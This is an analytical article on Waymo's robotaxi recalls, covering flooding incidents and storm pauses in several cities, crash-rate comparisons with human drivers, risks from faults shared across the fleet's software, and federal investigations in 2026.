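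In five of its eight recalls, counting the one over manual traffic control, Waymo had finished the repair before it filed. The other three concerned flooded roads, freeway construction zones and closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had to restrict its service while it looked for a solution to each. Whether it restricts service seems to depend on whether it has a repair ready. On November 19 it followed both patterns.

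There is a good argument for updating the cars' software before filing a recall. Until a car gets the new software, it might drive toward an officer, and a filing alone protects nobody. If a company had to file first, it would have to either delay the repair or rush the legal decision.

The drawback is that people outside the company learn of the danger late. If police officers directing traffic in October had known that a Waymo car might set off when a bus came between it and them, they could have stood where the car had a clear view, or waited for it to leave before releasing the cross traffic. Waymo announced the fault two weeks after, by its own account, the danger had passed. In the gates and chains recall, which NHTSA published in May 2025, the delay was more than four months.

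A recall filed after a software update can also make the repair look more settled than it is, because it records the update as the remedy even if nobody outside the company has tested it. Before the school bus recall, for example, the Austin school district complained in a letter that Waymo's updates were not working "as quickly as required", according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Violations continued after the recall. SelfDrivingCars360 put them at 24 or more, though that figure may include earlier ones.

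None of this shows that the update for manual traffic control is inadequate. The fault appears narrower than the one with school buses, and it should be fairly easy to test whether a car keeps track of a hidden officer. Waymo could put a car at a closed intersection, have someone in uniform signal it to stop, drive a bus between them, and repeat the test with different buses, distances and delays. Publishing the results would answer much of the criticism.

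Hogan wrote that robotaxis will have to encounter and solve countless odd situations like this as they come, just as human drivers do. That may be true of some, but buses and trucks block drivers' views at busy intersections every day, so Waymo's engineers could have anticipated that one might hide an officer. They could also have anticipated closed freeway lanes after the June recall. Waymo replied that such recalls are routine, which is less convincing for a fault it had already promised to fix than for a new one.

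## Flooded streets and the pauses in San Francisco

Waymo paused service in San Francisco twice in November 2026 because of flooding. It had issued the relevant recall that spring, after one of its cars drove into deep water in San Antonio.

### The car in Salado Creek

On April 20, heavy rain flooded part of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software in an empty Waymo car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in anyway. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, according to *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026). No one was hurt.

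In the recall report that NHTSA published, Waymo said that on a faster road its car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane it may not be able to cross. In San Antonio, the software detected the possible danger and the car drove on anyway, whereas in the freeway construction zones the software often failed to detect the closure.

Waymo left the cause field blank in its filing. The Next Web wrote that the decision system had "no hard-stop condition" for water in its path, which is plausible but does not come from the filing. The software might instead have had such a rule but estimated the chance of deep water at just below the level that triggers it. Or it might have rated stopping on a 40 mph road as the greater risk.

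Fox Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day, both tagged as a "considerable" threat. Four months earlier, on Christmas Day 2025, Waymo had paused its San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. It is unclear whether the Texas warnings came before the car reached the water. If they did, Waymo could have kept the car out of the creek without better software by pausing service in San Antonio too.

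The same day, Waymo changed its weather rules and maps to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. On April 24 its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles across both generations of the ADS. The published recall report is dated May 6, but NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dates the company's report to May 1, the last of the five working days the law allows.

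Waymo's San Antonio service was down for weeks, the company's longest shutdown up to then, according to The Washington Times (2026). By May 13 the cars were driving there again but not yet picking up passengers.

### Why standing water is hard to judge

Still water reflects more light when the light strikes it at a shallow angle. It reflects about 2 percent of light coming from directly above, but about two-thirds of the light from a sensor 2 meters above the road when the flooded patch is 30 meters ahead. Most of a lidar pulse therefore bounces forward, away from the car, and the lidar may record nothing where the water is. If the pulse bounces from the water to a parked van and back along the same path, the software may place part of the van below the road.

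A gap or an upside-down van in the lidar data is a good clue that the road is wet, but a much weaker clue to the water's depth, because a film of rain on smooth asphalt can produce the same effects. At a distance, cameras mostly record reflections of the sky, buildings and brake lights, and up close, floodwater is usually too muddy to show the bottom. Radar is no better at measuring depth, because the short radio waves that cars use penetrate less than a millimeter of water. None of these sensors can reliably measure the depth of a muddy flood from a safe distance.

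Small differences in depth greatly affect whether a car can drive safely through water. An electric car that weighs 2 metric tons and has a floor of about 8 square meters floats once the water rises 25 centimeters above the floor, provided none leaks in. If the floor is 15 centimeters off the road, the car floats in 40 centimeters of water. At 28 centimeters, the water already supports half the car's weight, which leaves the tires with about half their usual grip against a current. The same car could drive slowly through 10 centimeters without trouble.

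A stored map can't show where the water is, because a flood spreads or drains within minutes. Floodwater also hides the lane markings and curbs that help a car check its position. But a map that includes the height of the road could help the software estimate depth. Still water is level, so if its edge meets the road 40 centimeters above the lowest point of a dip, the water there is about 40 centimeters deep. This calculation would fail if traffic hid the water's edge, the water was flowing fast, or the flood had washed away part of the road. Waymo has not said whether its cars make this calculation.

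Other vehicles also give a rough idea of the water's depth. Water up to the hubs of a parked car's wheels is around 30 centimeters deep. A delivery truck that drives through safely is a less useful guide, because it sits higher than a robotaxi.

### Driving on or stopping

A car traveling at 40 mph on a wet road needs about 53 meters to stop with gentle braking and about 32 with hard braking. If the software detects deep water with high confidence only when the car is 30 meters away, the car can't stop in time, and hard braking could also cause a rear-end collision. Slowing down early is therefore sensible. At 20 mph, the car needs only about 8 meters to stop with hard braking, so it can get close enough to estimate the depth more accurately and still stop. The car in San Antonio slowed down but did not stop.

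A rule that the car must stop for any water it can't measure would keep it out of deep water but also cause many unnecessary stops, because nearly all the water on the road on a rainy day is shallow. Suppose Waymo's cars come to 1,000 wet stretches, of which five are too deep, and the software flags 99 percent of the deep ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the shallow ones. The cars would stop about 55 times, and about 50 of those stops would be unnecessary. Each one would leave a taxi standing in a lane during a storm.

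Stopping isn't always safe for the passengers either, because the water may rise around the car. The best option is often to turn around, take a side street or pull over on higher ground, but the software must detect the flood early enough to do so and confirm that the next street is passable. A car that reaches deep water could warn the rest of the fleet within seconds, but such warnings would cover only streets that a Waymo car had recently tried.

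### Atlanta, and a remedy still to come

A month after the restrictions took effect, Waymo cars drove into floodwater in Atlanta. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the local news outlet AJC, was in one that got stuck three times, and her usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours (AJC, 2026). Footage showed another car standing in water almost up to its headlights, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

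Waymo blamed the "unpredicted and rapid nature of this storm". Claims Journal (2026) reported that the company uses National Weather Service alerts to guide its plans, and that the stranded car reached the flooded road before the service had issued any. This is a reasonable explanation for why the restrictions failed, but restrictions that depend on forecasts can't protect against a storm that forecasters miss. Once a car has reached the water, its safety depends on the software that Waymo had just recalled.

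Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta and Texas, where forecasters expected more storms over the holiday weekend, according to AP's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas*. By May 25, Semafor counted six cities without service. San Antonio riders had at most a little over a week of service between the two shutdowns, and possibly none.

Waymo resumed service in Atlanta before the end of May. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, told AJC that this was too soon. She argued that Georgians must prove they can handle ordinary road conditions to get a license, and that Waymo should meet the same standard. The comparison is weak, because road tests don't include flash floods and many licensed drivers misjudge them. Her other demand, that companies show they can drive safely in bad weather before they carry passengers, is much stronger. As far as is publicly known, Waymo reopened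 in Atlanta with the same driving software that had just failed there.

Some coverage made the repair sound more complete than it was. Electrek (2026) said the recall was handled entirely through an over-the-air software update, and the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) referred to an interim software update that every car had received. The recall report mentions only changes to the maps and to the conditions in which the cars may drive. Waymo told Traffic Technology Today that it was still working on "additional software safeguards".

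It is unclear whether Waymo ever installed a permanent remedy. NHTSA had asked for one in an amended recall report, but on May 22 Fox Business reported that Waymo was still developing it. NHTSA published an amended report for the June freeway recall within three weeks of the first filing, but it does not seem to have published one for the flood recall. Waymo may have changed the software over the summer without the change becoming public. If it did, the November storms were the new software's first big test in San Francisco.

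### November 18 in San Francisco

The storm arrived during the Wednesday morning commute. Edward Frazer got into a Waymo in North Beach at around 8:50 a.m., judging by a post he wrote an hour and a half later. He still hadn't reached Mission Bay, roughly three miles away, and wrote that the car had pulled over more than ten times and that he could no longer contact Waymo's support staff. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that Frazer's video appears to show the car on Townsend Street, with water pooling in front of it.

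At about 10:20 a.m., water was spouting from manholes at Oak and Cole Streets, beside the Golden Gate Park Panhandle, and had flooded two lanes of Oak. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water in one of the few lanes that drivers could still use. Julia Daniel, who filmed it, complained to Waymo that the car was blocking the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Several Waymos were apparently stalled on Oak Street that morning.

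Another Waymo car was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. It is unclear when this happened, or whether water damage or the car's software stopped it. At around 10:35 a.m., firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater at Alemany and Bayshore boulevards. In the Mission District, water on part of Harrison Street reached about three feet.

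Waymo paused service at about 11 a.m. Soon after, its app showed riders the message, "We'll be back when road conditions improve and the forecast is clear." Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reported that the pause covered the whole regional service area, from San Francisco down the Peninsula to the South Bay. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, mentioned only San Francisco, as did several headlines.

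Rides had not resumed by 3 p.m., and Barmann wrote that afternoon that Waymo had suspended service for the rest of the day. It is unclear exactly when service resumed, but it was presumably running by Sunday, November 22, when Waymo announced that it would pause again.

Waymo said it had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back its operations before stopping them. That probably meant fewer cars got stuck. But if Frazer's car began pulling over soon after he got in, Waymo had signs of trouble well before 11 a.m. The limits it adopted in April might not have helped, since Waymo designed them for faster roads and the cars in San Francisco got stuck on ordinary city streets.

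The cars on Oak Street also made the opposite mistake from the one in San Antonio. A car that stops for water it can't judge is doing what the May recall required. The problem in San Francisco was where the cars stopped and how long they stayed there while other drivers were still getting through. The November stops therefore don't show whether Waymo had installed a permanent remedy. New software might have made the cars more cautious, or they might always have stopped for water on slow streets.

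Frazer guessed that too many riders were calling support at once. If he was right, the overload was a smaller version of the one in the December 2025 blackout, when requests from the cars overwhelmed remote assistance. Different staff may answer riders and help the ADS, so his experience doesn't show that the cars were also waiting for help. If they were, an agent looking through a car's cameras couldn't have measured the water's depth either.

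California's freeway ban was unrelated to weather, though Focal News wrote that both the ban and the pause raised questions about how ready the technology was for extreme weather.

### The pause of November 23

The second pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday, before the main storm. Waymo announced it on Sunday, citing "severe atmospheric river forecasts, historic King Tides, and public safety advisories" (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of very moist air that can bring days of heavy rain. King tides are the highest tides of the year. The two are worse together because a high tide can slow the drainage of rainwater into the bay. San Francisco's storm drains and sewers share the same pipes, which the previous week's storm had already overwhelmed.

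Accounts differ slightly on whose idea the pause was. Waymo said it was acting "proactively". Mayor Daniel Lurie announced on Sunday night that the company had agreed to pause (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). "Agreed" suggests that the city had asked, but Lurie also said, "We appreciate their decision". The two sides had probably discussed it, since Waymo was already in contact with city emergency officials during the first storm. There is no sign of a formal order. City officials had asked everyone to avoid nonessential travel, and continuing to offer taxi rides would have fit poorly with that request.

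Neither Waymo nor Lurie gave an end date. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reported that the mayor said the pause would continue indefinitely. Forecasters expected high-tide flooding until at least Thursday, Thanksgiving Day, with the tides peaking on Tuesday and Wednesday. If Waymo waited for a clear forecast, as it had promised riders the week before, the pause lasted most of the holiday week. It is unclear when rides resumed, or whether Waymo paused again before early December.

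The 4 a.m. start had a practical advantage because few people ride at that hour, so most cars can reach a depot before the streets fill with traffic or water. When Waymo paused service at 11 a.m. on November 18, its cars and passengers were spread across a flooded city, and the pause came too late to help a car already stuck on Oak Street.

### What a pause costs, and what a stopped car costs

Waymo loses roughly 29,000 rides for each full day without service in the Bay Area. It gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September, and around 57 percent of its combined San Francisco and Los Angeles fleet was in the Bay Area. This estimate assumes that cars in both areas carry equal numbers of riders. The loss could be higher on a stormy day because more people want a taxi when it rains.

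Most of those riders can take a bus or another taxi, though probably with a longer wait. If each lost 15 minutes, the total would be more than 7,000 hours, spread across many people. The loss is greater for someone who can't drive or walk far and depends on the service. Lurie also advised residents to do their errands and holiday travel on Monday, before the worst of the weather, but Waymo's pause had already begun.

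A stopped car affects people who never chose to ride in one. The clearest evidence comes from the December 2025 blackout. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 Waymo cars by hand, and that the city's first responders moved at least two of them. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Two days after the blackout, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews in an earthquake, fire or flood. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco at the time and has more now.

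Nothing suggests that a Waymo car delayed the rescue at Alemany and Bayshore during the November 18 flooding, although one was disabled elsewhere on Bayshore Boulevard that day. But crews most need clear roads when the fewest lanes are passable, and a car stopped in the shallowest lane can hold up everyone behind it, including a fire engine. Tens of thousands of short delays are worth accepting to avoid even a small chance of another 40-minute wait for an ambulance.

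The argument for pausing is weaker if riders switch to cars with human drivers, who also drive into floods. When the city has asked people to stay home, some riders will cancel their trips instead, which strengthens the case for a pause. Frequent false alarms would also be a problem, because people can't plan around a taxi service that shuts down whenever it might rain hard.

Waymo could keep more of its service running by closing only the areas most likely to flood. The part of Harrison Street that was under three feet of water is notorious for flooding, so the company could mark it on the map in advance. Flooding on Oak Street is harder to predict because the water there came up through manholes, so Waymo would need to know how full the sewers were as well as which streets are low. The city could supply some of that information, which would help human drivers as much as robotaxis. Until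 Waymo can get it, or its cars can get out of the way when they meet water, stopping the whole service before a severe storm is safer.

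## What the crash record says about these faults

Waymo has answered earlier criticism by citing its crash record, as Potter noted when reporting California's freeway ban. The company says its cars have 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers, and 82 percent fewer involving any injury. There is good evidence for a large reduction on city streets, but that evidence has little bearing on closed freeway lanes. Waymo compares crash rates only on surface streets, and entering a closed lane without hitting anything does not count as a crash.

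### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo's latest figures, announced on September 24, cover 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo gets its own crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

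Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the miles its cars drive in each part of a city, because robotaxis do a larger share of their driving in dense areas than people do, and crashes are more common there. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving downtown, their citywide average is three. If Waymo's cars do three-quarters of their driving downtown, the fair human rate to compare them with is five.

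After that adjustment, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. Waymo puts the difference at 55 serious crashes, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had 58, a reduction of about 95 percent. With so few crashes, that estimate is imprecise. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot get the police report in time, and two missing crashes would lower the reduction to 91 percent.

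Waymo researchers also wrote the newest peer-reviewed study, *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues). The main independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by auto insurers, which published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) in July. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re did with Waymo. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals.

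| Analysis | Driverless miles | Basis of comparison | Any injury | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | Crash reports, adjusted for location | 82% fewer | 95% fewer |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million, through September 2025 | Crash reports, adjusted for location, hour and day | 82% fewer (77 to 88) | 90% fewer (78 to 100) |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Crashes a person would normally report to the police | 81% fewer | Not given |
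| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Liability insurance claims | 92% fewer injury claims | Not given |

Scanlon and colleagues added the time of day to the benchmark because human drivers crash two to six times as often between midnight and 4 a.m. as they do on average. Those hours account for 1.5 percent of human driving and four times that share of Waymo's, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). A benchmark that ignores the hour therefore makes Waymo look worse than it should. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 359 injury crashes in this study, 189 of which would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

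IIHS had to make more judgments. It started with the reports that robotaxi companies filed with NHTSA, then removed duplicates and anything that was not a real crash on a public road with the automation engaged. Of the remaining 736 crashes, its researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 percent to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and left the scene. Of the crashes they counted, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which put the rate for those cars 68 percent below that of human drivers.

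Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures can be right, because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries and its data stopped at 2024. Still, the reduction in minor crashes may be much smaller than the reduction in injury crashes.

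Even IIHS had to use the mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily, and other robotaxi companies don't publish theirs. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes overall, for example, they will make up a smaller share of the total. The results agree with earlier rate studies on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but this method cannot show how much the total fell.

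### Disputes over the benchmark

Some critics think the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) called it "way too low". Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This is a fair defense of the statistic, but it does not show that the cars are safe enough. A stricter benchmark also seems unlikely to reverse the result. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64 percent lower than theirs.

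Newer cars with better safety features are another possible benchmark. The Swiss Re study found that Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models and 92 percent fewer than drivers overall. A comparison with professional drivers would also be useful. Waymo says no public data exist for taxis and ride-hailing across a wide range of crash types, although *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites Chen and Shladover's 2024 comparison with Uber drivers in San Francisco.

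The human injury rate also depends on an estimate of how many crashes go unreported. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32 percent of injury crashes, so it counts every 68 reported crashes as 100. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage from 82 to 74 percent. Waymo concedes that a national estimate may not fit each city. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those results do not depend on the estimate.

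Another concern is that Waymo's injury rate may be low partly because its cars often drive empty, and a crash can't injure passengers who aren't there. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* reports that the cars carried a passenger for only about 54 percent of their miles in California. Waymo responds that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether the car is occupied, also fell by 82 percent. Even if all the injury crashes had happened during the miles with a passenger, the rate for those miles would be about 1.25 per million, 67 percent below the human rate.

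Waymo also combines many versions of its software in one average. It says that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each group to compare, and that recent miles make up most of the total. Both points are true, but a bad release that ran for two months could barely change an average covering several years. Bad weather also affects the comparison, because when Waymo pauses service for a storm, human drivers stay on the road and their crashes still count toward the benchmark. The effect on the overall average is probably small, since severe storms are rare in most of these cities.

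### Deaths and freeways

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. If human drivers on the same streets had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, equally safe robotaxis would average 2.7 in 271 million miles, but about 7 percent of the time they would have none by chance. Even zero fatal crashes over that distance would therefore not show, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that the robotaxis were safer.

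The right benchmark for deaths also varies greatly by place. Waymo's researchers found that human drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston. The company publishes such benchmarks before it has enough miles to use them, which should make it harder to pick a favorable one later. It also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but a simulation of known crashes cannot include dangers that only a robotaxi would create.

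Waymo describes its freeway miles as "limited" and does not publish their share of the total. The latest data include only about six months of public freeway service, from November 2025 to May 2026, and end three months before the first closed-lane entry of the fall. Waymo plans to publish a separate freeway comparison once it has enough miles.

Freeways will also be a harder test per mile. Across the 50 urban areas in Waymo's study, the human fatal crash rate was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, so a robotaxi with the same fatal crash rate on both would compare much less favorably with human drivers on freeways. Quartz (2026) reported a similar concern among analysts, who noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This does not make the comparison unfair, because the human benchmark comes from the same areas, but it limits how far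 the results apply elsewhere.

### Why the average hides a dangerous fault

A car that drives into a closed lane may come within a meter of a worker without appearing in the crash data. Waymo's comparison also counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo car. If a driver swerved to avoid the car and hit a barrier, the crash would not count. The same rule applies to human drivers, so the comparison is fair, but the rule leaves out some of the harm a badly placed car can cause.

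Streetsblog USA made the same criticism of the IIHS study, which does not cover robotaxis that block emergency vehicles or pass school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* noted that Waymo reported no collisions from its school bus fault. The manual traffic control fault led to a collision, but one crash would barely change the average over hundreds of millions of miles.

Even a fault that often hurt people could be hard to detect in the crash totals. Eleven Waymo cars entered closed lanes over a 40-day period. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo's cars would drive at least 20 million miles in that time. Over that distance, average human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 13. If each closed-lane entry had a 10 percent chance of seriously injuring a worker, the 11 entries would add about one injury crash on average. Waymo's injury-crash rate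 would then be 81 percent below the human rate instead of 82 percent.

The change would be bigger for serious crashes alone. Over 20 million miles, human drivers would have about four, and Waymo's cars would have about 1.3 instead of 0.2. Waymo could still report almost 70 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers while a single fault seriously injured about ten road workers a year. The DMV could therefore be right to call Waymo's freeway driving a hazard even if the company's overall record were excellent.

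A direct comparison with human drivers would require knowing how often they enter closed lanes or ignore a traffic officer, and no agency appears to count this systematically. People do both, sometimes while drunk or distracted, so Waymo's rate could be lower than theirs, but its crash record cannot show whether it is.

### Eleven entries without a collision

None of the 11 closed-lane entries in the fall caused a collision or an injury, a fact that both Rivers and Waymo mentioned. It is reassuring, but 11 is a small number. If each entry has the same chance p of a collision, the chance that all 11 end safely is (1 − p)^11. The highest value of p that would still produce such a run at least 5 percent of the time is:

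1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24

The entries are therefore consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a collision risk of up to about 24 percent per entry. This is an upper limit, and the real risk may be far lower. To bring the limit below 1 percent by the same method, Waymo would need 299 entries without a collision.

The calculation assumes that the entries are independent, which is doubtful. Three cars entered the closure near Burlingame on November 5. If they drove through the same gap within a few minutes, the workers and trucks were probably in much the same places each time, so the second and third safe passages added little new evidence. Three more cars entered closed lanes on November 9. If each group of three counts as one event, there are only seven events, and the upper limit rises to about 35 percent.

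Missing data could instead lower the limit. Waymo would almost certainly learn of a collision in a closed lane but might miss an entry in which nothing happened. If there were 20 harmless entries instead of 11, the limit would be about 14 percent. Details of each entry would be better evidence, such as how fast the car was going, how close it came to a person and whether it was already braking. Waymo's sensors should have recorded this, but the company has not published it.

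### One fault in every car

Waymo's cars run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake at the same place, which human drivers rarely do. Suppose 20 cars pass each of 1,000 freeway closures. If each human driver has a one in 1,000 chance of misreading a closure, about 20 cars will enter closures, at nearly as many different sites. If software misreads one of the 1,000 layouts every time, 20 cars will also enter closures, but all at the same site.

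The danger to the crew differs even though the average is identical. Workers who have just dodged one car may reasonably expect the next driver to notice them, but the next robotaxi is likely to repeat the error. The 20 entries also provide about as much statistical evidence as one. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals as if crashes were separate events. That is reasonable for most collisions on city streets, where other drivers and local conditions vary, but it would be a poor assumption for closures.

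Because the cars share software, an update can also introduce a fault throughout the fleet within days, as happened with school buses in 2025. Waymo can limit this risk by updating a few cars first, but such a trial works best for common faults. At the rate of the fall entries, a two-week trial in 5 percent of the fleet would produce about 0.2 entries on average, so engineers would most likely see none and release the software.

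The same property makes repairs far more effective. A person who drives into a closed lane by mistake may be more careful afterward, but other drivers learn nothing from it. Waymo can study one car's mistake and correct it in thousands of cars, as it did for the manual traffic control fault. It can also take every car off freeways with one decision, which no authority could easily do with human drivers who share a bad habit.

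These advantages depend on finding the right cause. An incomplete repair leaves the same weakness in every car, and the June update gave Waymo reason to send its cars back to freeways where the fault could recur. A large fleet helps in one respect, because it encounters rare situations sooner than a small one. Waymo may prevent many later entries if it keeps all its cars away from similar closures after the first car enters one, but more cars repeat the mistake if it waits.

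### Federal investigations in late 2026

NHTSA's newest investigation of Waymo is the school bus recall query, RQ26006. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency's filing refers to "a large number of reported incidents".

The other investigation concerns a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. The child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off hours, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). Other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA the day it happened and said the child had minor injuries, according to the agency's notice opening a preliminary evaluation, PE26001 (NHTSA, 2026). There is no public sign that NHTSA has closed the evaluation.

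The car's speed before the child appeared may matter more than how quickly it braked afterward. If a child runs out eight meters ahead and a car takes 0.3 seconds to react before braking hard, it stops in about five meters from 15 mph. From 25 mph, it is still going about 17 mph when it reaches the child. A careful driver who saw double-parked cars and children outside a school would already have slowed down.

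The collision is presumably one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's latest data, compared with 93 expected for human drivers. That 93 percent reduction is good evidence that Waymo's cars hit fewer pedestrians, but it does not show whether this car approached the school too fast. If it did, every other car with the same software might do the same.

NHTSA can close a preliminary evaluation or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. Neither of these investigations covers closed freeway lanes or manual traffic control. For those faults, the agency has Waymo's recall reports, and it could open another recall query if the cars fail again after the repairs.
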